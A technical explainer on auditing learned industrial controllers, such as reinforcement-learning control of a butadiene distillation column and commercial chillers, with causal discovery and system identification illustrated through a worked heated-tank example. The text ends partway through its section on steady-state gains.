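# System identification and causal discovery for auditing learned industrial controllers

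## What does a learned industrial controller do, and what would an auditor need to know?

An industrial controller is a device or program that keeps a physical process near a desired state by repeatedly measuring and adjusting it. Refineries, chemical works, power stations and the cooling plants of large buildings all use such controllers, and engineers have traditionally written their rules by hand. A small number of plants have handed part of the work to learned controllers, whose rules are fitted to data or trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning). No engineer wrote these rules, so anyone who has to vouch for the plant needs another way to find out what the controller does. Two families of statistical methods might help. Causal discovery tests which quantities in a set of records affect which others, and system identification fits equations to the inputs and outputs of a process.

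### The control loop

The main parts of a control system are easy to see in a student laboratory rig that Åström and Östberg described in 1986, a pair of connected transparent water tanks. *A modular framework for stabilizing deep reinforcement learning control* (Loewen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses this rig as its example. Sensors report the water levels, and each reading is a measurement. A pump is the actuator, the device that acts on the process. The controller compares a measured level with its setpoint, the level it tries to hold, and adjusts the pump speed. When students pour in water from a pitcher, they create a disturbance, an influence on a measurement that the controller does not set. The rig operates in closed loop because the pump changes the level and the level changes the pump speed. It would operate in open loop if the pump ran through a fixed programme of speeds regardless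 of the level.

The standard hand-written rule is PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, first proposed in 1922. It computes its correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. The integral term, which tracks the accumulated error, gives the controller a memory. On the tank rig, a controller with only the proportional term left a large lasting error in the level, and adding the integral term reduced it. Many plants also run advanced process control (APC) above the PID loops, using a mathematical model to predict the plant's response and send setpoints to the loops.

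In a factory, these rules run on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged computers wired to the equipment, or on a distributed control system (DCS), which links many controllers and operator screens. Every 100 to 1,000 milliseconds, the controller scans all its input signals, executes its logic and writes its output signals (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, *Spec2Control*, 2025). A large DCS may handle hundreds of thousands of sensors and actuators, each with a tag, a short name such as LT-104 for a level transmitter. A controller's writable variables are the values it can set, including valve positions, heater powers and the setpoints of other loops. A database called the plant historian stores the tagged values with their times and is an auditor's main source of data.

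Industrial plants have layers of protection. An interlock is logic that blocks an action unless certain conditions hold. In one example from Koziolek and colleagues, acid may flow into a reactor only while the reactor is between 20% and 90% full. A safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors and logic separate from the ordinary controls, shuts equipment down when a measurement crosses a dangerous limit, regardless of what the controller commands. It can limit the damage from a bad control decision, but an auditor can learn very little from its records about why the controller made that decision.

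### Where the learned part sits

The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2022) distinguishes three positions for AI in plant control. The AI can suggest setpoints to operators, enter setpoints into conventional loops itself, or directly set the manipulated variable, such as a valve opening. The position matters to an auditor because a setpoint reaches the process only through the loop beneath it. Its effect depends on both the loop and the equipment, so retuning the loop changes the effect even if the equipment stays the same. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022), Hiroaki Kanokogi of Yokogawa said that staff still have to watch an AI that controls the process directly from the control room, as they do with PID and APC.

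The best-documented case of direct control is a distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan, where ENEOS Materials (formerly a business unit of JSR) separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Nearly all public information about it comes from Yokogawa, which supplied the controller, or from coverage that Yokogawa sponsored, so the performance figures deserve some caution, more than the description of the set-up does.

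According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators used to adjust two valves on a column at an ENEOS chemical plant about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. The learned controller now writes those two valve settings. Engineers trained it on a simulator of the plant and checked its behaviour against past and live data. Then, for six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system (DCS). Direct control began with a 35-day run in January and February 2022, and in 2026 ENEOS reported more than four years of use. Rule-based limits constrain what the controller may write, the existing alarms and interlocks stay active, and operators can stop it and return to conventional control. ENEOS staff say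 it holds the level within 5% of target.

Published accounts seem to differ on how long the controller's rule stays frozen. An article in the trade magazine PTQ's *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025) reports that the model resumed after a routine shutdown without retraining. Yokogawa (2023) states that the same model could remain in use even after modifications to the plant. Yet in Yokogawa's customer account, *"A world's first" is now routine*, a new version began operation in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown, and plant personnel were already working on the next one. The accounts are compatible if the old version could have continued but engineers replaced it anyway, or if they concern different shutdowns. Nothing in them suggests that the rule changes from day to day. But it can change when engineers replace the model, and the historian at Yokkaichi must hold data from at least two versions,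 as well as from the months when people typed the values in.

A chiller plant, which makes the cold water for air conditioning, gives the contrasting case. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, report live trials by DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane at two sites, a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. Every five minutes the learned controller took in 50 measurements and wrote 12 setpoints, along with commands that switched equipment on and off. It chose them by search:

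1. It generated up to 100,000 candidate actions that satisfied 59 constraints on what it was allowed to write.
2. For each candidate, a set of neural networks predicted energy use and 24 constrained measurements. The networks had the same design and different random starting weights, so the spread of their answers served as a gauge of uncertainty.
3. It discarded candidates likely to break a limit on those measurements, with a safety margin that grew with the spread.
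4. It usually wrote the candidate with the best energy score, and sometimes an exploratory one, picked partly because the networks disagreed about it.

The outcome also depended on a hand-written heuristic that decided how many chillers should run, and on the building management system, which could alter an action before passing it to the equipment.

The system retrained its networks every day on the data collected so far, which makes it an adaptive controller, one whose rule changes while it runs. Luo and colleagues measured energy savings of 9% and 13% against Trane's conventional controller by alternating the two daily for three months. An auditor reading the historian data from that period would find the same hand-written rule every second day and a slightly different learned rule on each day between. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rightly treats these trials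 as two field experiments and not as evidence of a lasting rollout.

Google's data-centre cooling system came earlier and is better known, but less has been published about it. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how a system that had advised operators since 2016 began implementing its own actions. Every five minutes it took a snapshot from thousands of sensors. It checked its chosen actions against the operators' list of safety constraints, the local control system checked them again, and operators could leave AI control at any time. The system improved with more data. Over nine months, the gain in cooling efficiency rose from 12% to around 30%, while the training set grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao also expected to widen the boundaries within which the system could optimise,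 so both its limits and its control rule were due to change.

The 2026 economics survey does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it is not predictive control. Luo and colleagues describe their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres, which is some evidence that Google's system uses reinforcement learning, but the description is too vague to settle the question. The label matters less to an auditor than the fact that the control rule changed. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes the system as still running and continuously adapting. However, the 40% energy cut it cites dates from 2016, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that Lazic and colleagues criticised that claim in 2018 for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

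More recently, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated learned controllers directly run acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. It said the controllers were trained on a simulator and operate within the plant's existing safety functions. The company reported early reductions of 10% to 15% in the use of steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the acid gas), with a detailed evaluation still under way, but did not state whether the controllers keep learning in service. In data centres, the digital-twin paper cites a 2025 report by Zhan and colleagues that a controller trained on logged data cut energy use in a production facility by 14% to 21%. Such deployments are still scattered. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes learned control of production-scale data centres as "in its early stages", and the review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization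 in Data Centers* (2026) finds that deployment evidence lags behind the algorithms.

### What the plant does and what the controller does

An auditor of any of these systems has two questions to answer, and they are easy to confuse. The first is how the plant responds when the controller writes a different value: which measurements change, by how much and how soon. The answer is an influence map, which lists the measurements that each writable variable affects, with the size and delay of each effect. The second question is what the controller will write, given certain measurements. The answer is the control rule, the function that turns measurements, and sometimes their history, into values for the writable variables. In reinforcement learning, this function is called a policy.

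At Yokkaichi, the influence map would describe how far the column level moves when a valve opens slightly further, and the control rule would describe how far the controller opens the valve when the level drops. An auditor needs the map to know what damage an extreme value could do, and the rule to know whether the controller would ever write one. They change for different reasons, since dirt in a heat exchanger alters the map and retraining alters the rule. The historian records the effects of both in the same data columns because they form one feedback loop, and feedback can hide a real effect.

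A control rule can depend on more than current readings. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, trained a controller for industrial air compressors in simulation. Their network has a memory component and takes in demand forecasts, so it can respond to the same pressure reading with different commands, depending on earlier inputs and the forecast.

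### Why the documents may not settle either question

A plant's piping-and-instrumentation diagrams show its vessels, pipes, valves and sensors. Its input/output lists name the tags, and its control narratives describe in prose what the automation should do, sometimes over more than 500 pages. Koziolek and colleagues warn that these narratives "may be inexact, inconsistent, and incomplete". Better drafting would help only partly, because much of the influence map is not the kind of information that drawings record.

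The chiller trials provide many examples. Running two chillers took more energy than running one when the building load was around 200 tons (a ton of cooling is roughly 3.5 kW), but less at 800 tons. The same writable variable therefore had effects of opposite sign, and a piping diagram would not show the load at which the effect reverses. In cold weather, some chiller plants cool the water without running the compressors, and some of the controller's actions then have no effect. Fouling degrades a chiller over months or years until a cleaning restores it at once. Recalibrating a sensor makes its readings jump. During the experiment, engineers also made several changes to the software that translated the controller's actions into equipment commands, so the same written value may have produced different commands in July and October.

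Documents reveal even less about the control rule. A design diagram can list every input to a network, but it does not show which inputs affect the output. Luo and colleagues found that their early networks' predictions of energy use often depended only on the state of the plant, not on the proposed actions. The hand-written controller that had produced most of the training data had barely varied its actions, so leaving them out added little prediction error, and the networks looked fine by that ordinary measure. The team discovered the problem by changing one action at a time in the network's input and comparing the predicted change with what cooling engineers expected. At Yokkaichi, the operators noticed the unexpected behaviour. During the first 35 days, several of them phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was using the valves in ways they had not thought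 of.

### A heated tank as a worked example

A very small plant is enough to keep the map and the rule apart. Take a tank of water with an electric heater and a valve that lets in cold water. The controller can write the heater power h and the valve opening v; the sensors measure the temperature T and the level L. All four are deviations from normal operation, so zero means "as usual" and a negative v means a valve further closed than usual. Time runs in equal steps, and from one step to the next:

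T(t+1) = 0.9 T(t) + 0.5 h(t) − 0.2 v(t) + noise

L(t+1) = 0.95 L(t) + 0.3 v(t) + noise

The factor 0.9 means that nine tenths of any temperature deviation survives to the next step, while the rest drains away as the tank exchanges heat with its surroundings. The level drifts back more slowly, at 0.95. The noise terms stand for disturbances such as a draught or a fluctuating outflow. Each has variance 1, and they are independent of each other and from step to step. The remaining numbers are the influence map, and every effect in it arrives one step after the controller writes the value:

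| Writable variable | Effect on temperature T | Effect on level L |
|---|---|---|
| Heater power h | +0.5 | none |
| Cold inlet valve v | −0.2 | +0.3 |

Three of the four possible effects exist. The heater does not affect the level.

One extra unit of heater power, held for a single step, raises the temperature by 0.5 at the next step, by 0.45 at the one after and by 0.405 after that. The noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 at every step. Even with both writable variables left at zero, the temperature varies with a standard deviation of about 2.3 and the level with a standard deviation of about 3.2. Nobody could see the heater's effect from a single step on a chart, and the valve's effect on temperature is even weaker.

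The tank is simpler than a real plant. Its effects never change sign, nothing wears out, and a fuller tank heats just as fast as an emptier one. One realistic feature is that its valve changes two measurements at once. Customers of Yokogawa's *AI Control Learning Service* build a simulator by system identification and then use it to train a controller. The standard simulator has one input and one output, and the company asks customers with more to consult it separately. A simulator of that kind for the valve and the level would omit the valve's cooling effect.

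The controller picks h and v by a control rule. The two equations don't specify this rule, and many different rules could run the same tank. A careful designer might cut the heater whenever the level falls, so that the heater never runs dry. The historian would then show heater power and level rising and falling together, even though the heater has no effect on the level. An auditor who concluded from this pattern that the heater affects the level would add a nonexistent fourth effect to the map and miss the protective behaviour that produced the pattern.

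## How do dependence tests show which settings affect which measurements?

An auditor might conclude that the heater affects the level by comparing their two columns in the historian and ignoring the rest. Dependence tests start with the same comparison, and the stronger ones then rule out other reasons why the two columns might move together. To compare the tests, suppose the tank runs in open loop for a while. At every step, h and v take fresh random values with variance 1, independent of each other and of everything that came before. Engineers call such signals white.

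### Correlation with a delay

Lagged correlation compares a writable variable x with a measurement y recorded τ steps later:

ρ(τ) = cov(x(t − τ), y(t)) / (σx σy)

Here cov is the covariance and σx and σy are the standard deviations. The heater's correlation with the temperature one step later is about 0.19, and the valve's is about −0.08. Both are small for effects of 0.5 and −0.2 because most of the temperature's variation at any moment comes from earlier inputs and noise.

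Auditors usually test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm in 5% of cases where no dependence exists. At that level, detecting a real effect four times out of five (80% power) takes about 210 samples for the heater and about 1,330 for the valve.

This test looks more reliable than it is when the signals are white, meaning random at every step. Operators seldom move a heater that way. Suppose instead that the heater power, like the temperature, keeps nine tenths of its deviation from one step to the next. Its correlation with the next temperature rises to 0.62, but the temperature now has a correlation of 0.50 with the next heater power, although it has no influence on the heater. The largest correlation, 0.72, comes at a delay of five steps, although the true delay is one. Autocorrelation, the dependence of a series on its own past, causes these changes.

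The same thing happens in nature. Runge, Nowack and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets*, examined 468 months of sea-surface temperatures in the tropical Pacific and air temperatures over British Columbia. Physically, the ocean affects the air there, not the reverse, but the two series were correlated in both directions.

Autocorrelation also makes a record look more informative than it is. If the valve stays still, the tank's temperature and level are unrelated, but both drift slowly, so for this comparison 1,000 samples carry about as much information as 80 independent ones. A standard correlation test that treated all 1,000 samples as independent would report a false link more than half the time.

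### Effects that correlation cannot detect

Correlation measures only how well a straight line fits. At the chiller plants that Luo and colleagues studied, running a second chiller raised energy use at light load and lowered it at heavy load. These effects could cancel out in a record that includes both loads, leaving no correlation between the number of chillers running and the energy used.

Mutual information covers such cases. It measures how far the joint distribution of two variables departs from what independence would give:

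I(X;Y) = ∬ p(x,y) ln [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] dx dy

This dependence measure is zero only if the variables are independent. In the chiller example, it would detect that energy use varies less with two chillers than with one, even if the average is the same.

Distance correlation reaches a similar end without estimating any probabilities. For every pair of moments i and j, the analyst takes the distance between the two x values and the distance between the two y values, then centres each table of distances by subtracting its row and column means and adding back the overall mean. With A and B as the centred tables:

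dCov²(x,y) = average of A(i,j) B(i,j)

dCor² = dCov²(x,y) / √(dCov²(x,x) dCov²(y,y))

If moments with similar x values also tend to have similar y values, the result is positive, whatever the shape of the curve. Kernel tests work the same way but measure similarity instead of distance, often with exp(−(x − x′)²/2l²), where l sets how close two values must be to count as similar.

None of these measures gives the sign of an effect, and all of them need more data than correlation does when the effect is linear. They also share correlation's worst fault, which is that it ignores other variables, so indirect paths and common drivers can produce false links. In simulations by Runge and colleagues, distance correlation on its own found the nonlinear links but also reported many false ones for this reason, especially between strongly autocorrelated series.

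### Prediction beyond the measurement's own past

Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger, deals with the measurement's memory directly. The analyst fits two regressions. The restricted one predicts the next temperature from past temperatures only, and the unrestricted one adds past heater powers. If the addition reduces the prediction error by more than chance would, the heater "Granger-causes" the temperature. Murphy and Benavoli (2026), in *Constraint- and Score-Based Nonlinear Granger Causality Discovery with Kernels*, give the usual test statistic:

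F = [ (SSRr − SSRu) / (pu − pr) ] / [ SSRu / (n − pu) ]

SSR is the sum of squared prediction errors, p is the number of fitted coefficients, n is the number of predictions, and the letters r and u mark the restricted and unrestricted models.

Predicting the tank's temperature from its own past leaves an error variance of 1.29. Adding the heater lowers it to 1.04, and adding the valve instead lowers it to 1.25. With 250 samples, the F statistic averages about 60 for the heater and 9 for the valve, and values above roughly 3.9 are significant at the 5% level. Controlling for past temperature changes the heater's correlation with temperature from 0.19 to 0.44 and the valve's from −0.08 to −0.18. The auditor can therefore detect the valve's effect with about 250 samples, where plain correlation needed 1,330. This uses the same historian data and requires no experiment.

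Ordinary Granger tests assume straight-line effects. Kernel versions, which Murphy and Benavoli review and extend, swap the linear regression for a flexible one and keep the comparison of errors. Transfer entropy goes further and drops the regression altogether. It is the information that the heater's past carries about the next temperature beyond what the temperature's own past already carries. When one step of history is enough:

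TE(h → T) = I( h(t) ; T(t+1) | T(t) )

The bar means "given". For bell-shaped (Gaussian) variables with linear effects, transfer entropy is half the logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances, so it agrees with Granger causality. For the heater it is ½ ln(1.29/1.04), or 0.11, and for the valve it is 0.016. Without those assumptions, transfer entropy can detect effects of any shape, but it requires estimating a joint distribution in several dimensions, and short records rarely contain enough data for that. *Sparse causality network retrieval from short time series* (2017) uses the Gaussian formula, estimating covariances for simulated linear series of 5 to 20,000 points and keeping only the transfer entropies that pass a significance test.

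### When one driver moves two columns

A Granger test between two series can still report a false effect when a third series drives both. Suppose an operator usually turns up the heater when opening the cold valve, to make up for the cold water, so the heater setting h and the valve opening v have a correlation of 0.8. The level responds only to the valve, but a test of heater against level that accounts for the level's own past gives a correlation of 0.23. With 250 samples, the test would falsely report a heater effect about 96% of the time.

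The valve's apparent effect on temperature also has the wrong sign. Its correlation with the next temperature is +0.19, as though opening the cold valve warmed the tank, because extra heat arrives with the cold water and outweighs its cooling effect.

The remedy is to condition on the third variable, which means testing for dependence between two variables among cases where the third has the same value. In the linear case this is partial correlation:

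ρ(x,y | z) = [ρ(x,y) − ρ(x,z) ρ(y,z)] / √[(1 − ρ(x,z)²)(1 − ρ(y,z)²)]

An equivalent recipe is to regress x and y on z separately and correlate what is left over. Meli (2024), in *Explainable Online Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems via Causal Discovery*, gives the general form, conditional mutual information, which is zero exactly when x and y are independent given z:

I(X;Y|Z) = ∫ p(z) I(X;Y | Z = z) dz

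This is the mutual information between x and y among cases that share one value of z, averaged over all the values z takes.

Once the auditor conditions on v, the link between heater and level disappears, and conditioning on h restores the valve's cooling effect to its proper sign. When the two signals are independent, as in the original open-loop run, the extra condition even helps a little, because it removes one more source of variation in the temperature:

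| What the test accounts for | Heater → T | Samples needed | Valve → T | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.19 | 210 | −0.08 | 1,330 |
| T's own past | 0.44 | 40 | −0.18 | 250 |
| T's own past and the other writable variable | 0.45 | 40 | −0.20 | 200 |

With the operator's habit in place, detecting the valve's effect on temperature takes about 550 samples, because only the valve movement that the heater doesn't share is informative. If h copies v exactly, there is no such movement, and the temperature responds to the shared movement with a coefficient of 0.3. Coefficients of 0.5 for the heater and −0.2 for the valve then fit the record no better than 0.3 and 0, or any other pair that sums to 0.3. No test can separate the two effects, however much data of this kind is collected, so someone has to move one setting without the other.

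### PCMCI+, step by step

Leaving third variables out of a dependence test risks false links, but a plant has hundreds of them, and conditioning on them all can hide true links. With 600 tags and 20 delays, the test would have 12,000 conditions, more than the number of samples in many records. Runge and colleagues showed that the problem appears with far fewer variables. In their climate example, they added an artificial series that was driven by Pacific temperatures but had no effect on Canada. A test that conditioned on everything then found the true link between the Pacific and Canada in only 53% of trials. Adding six more series, unrelated to the question, lowered the rate to 40%.

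Their algorithm, PCMCI, first selects the few conditions that matter and then tests each link given only those. The name combines Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour's PC algorithm with the momentary conditional independence (MCI) test. In the same climate example, PCMCI found the link in more than 80% of trials with all the extra series included. *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets* (Runge, 2020) extends it to PCMCI+, which also covers effects that appear within a single time step. On the tank, with white inputs and enough data, it would run as follows.

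1. **Selecting candidate parents.** The parents of a variable are its direct causes. For T(t+1), the algorithm lists every variable at every delay up to a chosen maximum. With a maximum of two steps there are eight candidates: T, L, h and v, each at t and at t − 1. It removes those with no dependence on T(t+1) at all, then those with none given the strongest remaining candidate, then given the strongest two, and so on. The strongest is T(t), and conditioning on it is enough to eliminate every false candidate that got through the opening round. T(t), h(t) and v(t) remain.
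2. **The MCI test.** For each link, the algorithm conditions on the selected parents of both ends. In the case of the valve it tests whether v(t) and T(t+1) are independent given T(t), h(t) and the parents of v(t). A white signal has no parents, but for a slow-moving one they would include its own recent values, which is how the test keeps autocorrelation from producing false links. For pairs recorded at the same instant, PCMCI+ repeats the test with other simultaneous variables added to the conditions.
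3. **Orienting the arrows.** A cause cannot come after its effect, so every link across time points forward. Simultaneous links need indirect clues. If A and B are both linked to C but not to each other, and A and B are independent as long as nobody conditions on C, then both arrows must point into C. Links without such a clue stay undirected. All the effects in the tank take one step, so time settles every arrow.

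The selection step can lose a weak effect because it starts by testing for plain dependence. The valve's plain correlation with temperature is only −0.08, so with 250 samples and a lenient 20% significance level, the valve would fail this first test about half the time. If the second step tests only the variables that passed, it would then miss the cooling effect, even though 250 samples are enough for the better-conditioned test to detect it. Testing every lagged pair again in the second step avoids this.

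The arrows in the finished graph show only direct effects. If the data include both a temperature setpoint and the valve that its control loop moves, the graph has no arrow from the setpoint to the temperature, because the setpoint affects the temperature only through the valve. To find everything a setpoint affects, an auditor has to follow the chains of arrows that start from it.

### What must hold for the arrows to be right

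PCMCI+ needs a record that contains every common cause of the variables in it. But weather, a shift in production or an operator's phone call can change both a writable variable and a measurement without having a tag in the historian. *High-recall causal discovery for autocorrelated time series with latent confounders* (Gerhardus and Runge, 2020) introduced LPCMCI, a variant that allows for hidden common causes. Gerhardus and Runge designed it because earlier methods that allowed for such causes missed many real links in autocorrelated data.

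Conditioning on a noisy record of a common cause only partly removes the false link that the cause creates. If the valve reading contained as much noise as signal, conditioning on it would shrink the false link between heater and level only from 0.23 to 0.14. White inputs avoid this problem for links from writable variables to measurements, because nothing else drives the inputs.

The method also relies on faithfulness, the assumption that an independence in the data comes from a missing arrow rather than from two effects that cancel. If the operator's habit gave h and v a correlation of 0.4 instead of 0.8, the heater's warming would exactly offset the valve's cooling, and v would show no plain correlation with the next temperature. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence here, but feedback can produce it by design.

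Stationarity means that the causal relations stay the same throughout the record. If scale on the heating element halves its effect midway, a single test on the whole record mixes the effects from the two periods. *Reconstructing regime-dependent causal relationships from observational time series* (2020) handles relations that switch between a few regimes by alternating between sorting the samples into regimes and running PCMCI on each regime. This method suits a plant with summer and winter modes better than one that drifts a little every day.

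It is hard to predict how much a broken assumption will degrade the results. *TCD-Arena* (Stein, Penzel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated series by breaking assumptions one at a time, in 33 ways and to increasing degrees. On average, PCMCI+ recovered lagged links only slightly better than raw cross-correlation, and a Granger-type regression on all variables did clearly better than both. The simulated systems had only five or seven variables, so conditioning on all of them did little harm. The argument for using PCMCI+ applies to much larger systems, such as industrial plants.

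The analyst also has to set the longest delay to search. Stein and colleagues found that every method with such a setting performed much worse when the limit was shorter than the real delays, but only slightly worse when it was too long. A slow effect, such as heat soaking through a thick vessel wall, needs a long limit.

### What the historian leaves out

Time order can orient an arrow only if the records are fine enough to show which change came first. Suppose one step of the tank takes a second and the historian stores one-minute averages. The heater's average then has a correlation of 0.40 with the temperature in the same minute and only 0.08 with the temperature in the next. Nearly all the dependence now appears within the same minute, so time order can't show its direction. In open loop, the auditor can still orient the arrow because they know the heater doesn't respond to the temperature.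 In closed loop, the heater and the temperature affect each other within the same minute.

Recording times can also obscure the order of events. *Causal discovery in a complex industrial system* (Mogensen, Rathsman and Nilsson, 2024) provides data from the helium cooling plant of the European Spallation Source, a neutron research facility in Sweden. The plant's sensors record at different times, so "one step earlier" has no natural meaning in the raw data. Malfunctioning sensors in such plants can also freeze at one value or jump.

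The operators' setpoints are also constant within each of the dataset's three periods, which matters more for an audit. A writable variable that never changes has no correlation, mutual information or transfer entropy with anything, even if changing it would strongly affect the plant. Meli applied PCMCI to a scaled-down water-treatment plant in Singapore and first removed nearly constant signals, which was sensible for detecting anomalies. The resulting graph contained 33 of the plant's 51 variables. In an audit, any variables missing from such a graph should be listed as untested, as would happen with an emergency dump valve that stayed shut all year.

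### Fifty thousand pairs

A plant with 100 writable variables and 500 measurements has 50,000 possible links. If none of them existed, testing each at the 5% level would still produce about 2,500 false alarms. Testing ten delays for each pair would multiply both the number of tests and the expected number of false alarms by ten.

The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each pair's p-value must then fall below 0.05/50,000, or one in a million, which keeps the chance of even one false link in the whole map below 5%. The stricter threshold also makes real effects easier to miss. Detecting the valve's influence on temperature, given the temperature's own past, would take about 1,040 samples instead of 250.

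A less strict rule, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false links among those reported. If 1,000 of the 50,000 pairs passed at a 5% share, each would have met a threshold of about one in a thousand, and about 50 would be false on average. At that threshold, detecting the valve's effect would take about 540 samples. Piping diagrams can also reduce the number of tests by ruling out pairs with no physical connection, but an out-of-date diagram could rule out a real link.

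The choice of rule depends on whether a false link or a missed one would do more harm. The lenient rule makes more sense for a first screening, since a missed link may leave a dangerous valve unexamined, whereas a false link leads an engineer to check a harmless one.

When the test finds no link between a setting and a measurement, a confidence interval for the effect is more informative than "no link". With 250 samples and white inputs, the tank data would typically give a 95% interval for the heater's effect on the level that extends about 0.12 either side of the estimate. At the Bonferroni-corrected confidence level, the margin grows to 0.31, so the interval could include an effect as large as the valve's.

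## How does system identification measure the size and timing of an effect?

A dependence test can show that the cold valve affects the tank's temperature, but an auditor who wants to know whether the valve could chill the tank past a limit also needs the size and timing of the effect. In system identification, an engineer decides how to move the inputs, records the plant's response, picks a form of equation, and adjusts its coefficients until its predictions match the record as closely as possible. Finally, the engineer checks the prediction errors on data not used in the fit. If the check fails, the equation may have the wrong form or the data may hold too little information, and the engineer returns to an earlier step.

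### Inputs that reveal their effects

Suppose someone sets the heater to h = 2 and leaves it there for the whole record. Since nobody knows the tank's normal state exactly, the analyst allows for an unknown constant c and, with the valve at rest, fits

T(t+1) = a T(t) + b h(t) + c

The heater and the constant together add 2b + c = 1 at every step. The true values, b = 0.5 and c = 0, fit the record, but so do b = 0 and c = 1, which would mean the heater does nothing, and b = −3 and c = 7, which would mean it cools the tank. More samples at the same heater setting would not show which values are correct.

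An input is persistently exciting if it varies enough for an analyst to separate effects that arrive after different delays. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition. The input record is copied into k rows of numbers, each shifted one step from the row above. The input is persistently exciting of order k if no row is a linear combination of the others. If a heater stays fixed at 2, every row is 2, 2, 2, so the input fails at order two. An analyst could not then tell an effect that arrives after one step from one that arrives after two. More complex models need inputs of higher order.

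*A Tutorial on the Non-Asymptotic Theory of System Identification* (2023) states the condition in terms of the regression. The covariance matrix of all the variables on the right-hand side of the equation, past outputs as well as inputs, must have full rank. If an operator always moves the heater and the valve together, the recorded data fail this version of the condition too.

By a formula that Sivaranjani and colleagues quote, only 35 steps of sufficiently varied input would determine every ten-step record that a noise-free version of the tank could produce. With noise, accuracy depends on how far the inputs move and for how long. Random inputs are a common choice, and *Learning Linear Systems under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) assumes that the engineer injects them, but this may be unsafe in a working plant. The instrument maker NI warns in its software documentation that arbitrary perturbations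 to the input of a chemical plant might cause an explosion.

### Fitting a linear equation

The standard starting point is the ARX model, short for "autoregressive with exogenous input":

y(t) = a₁ y(t−1) + … + aₙ y(t−n) + b₁ u(t−k) + … + bₘ u(t−k−m+1) + e(t)

Here y is a measurement, u is a writable variable and e is the part of y the other terms don't explain. The number k is the dead time, the number of steps before u affects y. Each additional writable variable adds its own b terms. Both tank equations are ARX models with one past output, one term for each input and a dead time of one step.

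For any choice of coefficients, the equation predicts each value from earlier data. Prediction-error fitting chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors. For an ARX model this is ordinary least squares, which a computer can solve directly. If the heater and the valve move as independent white signals and the record is long enough, the fit recovers the tank's true coefficients.

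A Granger test compares two such fits, one with the b terms for an input and one without. When the input has a single coefficient, the F statistic is the square of the ratio of that coefficient to its standard error. In a test of the heater alone with 250 samples, the coefficient is about 0.5 and its standard error is about 0.065. Their ratio is roughly 7.7, and squaring it gives the F value of about 60 from the dependence test. The test and the fit use the same arithmetic, but the fit also gives the auditor an estimate of the effect's size, which here is about 0.5.

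Choosing how many past values to include takes judgement. Enqvist notes in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems* that an ARX model with enough terms can approximate any linear system as closely as desired, given enough data. But every extra coefficient also fits some of the noise. According to Ljung's *Perspectives on System Identification*, a model with d coefficients fitted to N samples has a squared error on fresh data that averages about (1 + d/N)/(1 − d/N) times its squared error on the fitting data. For the tank's temperature equation, with three coefficients and 400 samples, the error on fresh data is about 1.5% higher. An equation with 100 writable variables at two delays each has at least 200 coefficients, so with the same 400 samples its squared error on fresh data would be roughly three times that on the fitting data.

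### Checking the errors on fresh data

Residuals are the differences between measured and predicted values. On data not used in the fit, they should not correlate with their own past values or with past inputs. With 400 samples, a correlation beyond about 0.1 in either direction is worth investigating. If an analyst left the heater out of the temperature equation, the residuals would have a correlation of 0.45 with the heater power one step earlier.

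The percentage of variation that a model explains is a much poorer check. On the tank, predicting that the next temperature will equal the present one explains 80% of the variation, while the true equation explains 85%. Almost all of the explained variation comes from the tank's slow drift, and very little comes from the two writable variables. This is how the chiller team's early networks could predict energy use well while ignoring the proposed actions.

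Simulation is a harder test because the analyst feeds the model only the recorded inputs and never corrects it with measured temperatures. The true equation then explains about 22% of the variation, while a model without inputs explains none. The rest of the variation comes from noise that the inputs can't predict. Engineers can also fit a model by minimizing its simulation error, a criterion called output error. Sivaranjani and colleagues point out that this criterion better reflects the model's long-term behavior, but the fit becomes a search that can end at the wrong answer.

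### From coefficients to lasting effects

The heater's coefficient of 0.5 describes one step. If the controller holds the heater one unit higher, each step adds another 0.5 and nine tenths of the earlier warming survives, so the temperature rises towards

0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5

This is the steady-state gain, the lasting change in a measurement per unit of lasting change in a writable variable. For an ARX model it is the sum of the b coefficients divided by one minus the sum of the a coefficients. The open-loop tank gives four of them:

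| Effect | Coefficient | Steady-state gain | Steps to reach 90% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater h → temperature T | 0.5 | 5 | 22 |
| Valve v → temperature T | −0.2 | −2 | 22 |
| Valve v → level L | 0.3 | 6 | 45 |
| Heater h → level L | 0 | 0 | – |

In one step, the valve moves the level by 0.3 and the heater moves the temperature by 0.5. But the valve's eventual effect is larger, because the level returns to normal more slowly than the temperature does.

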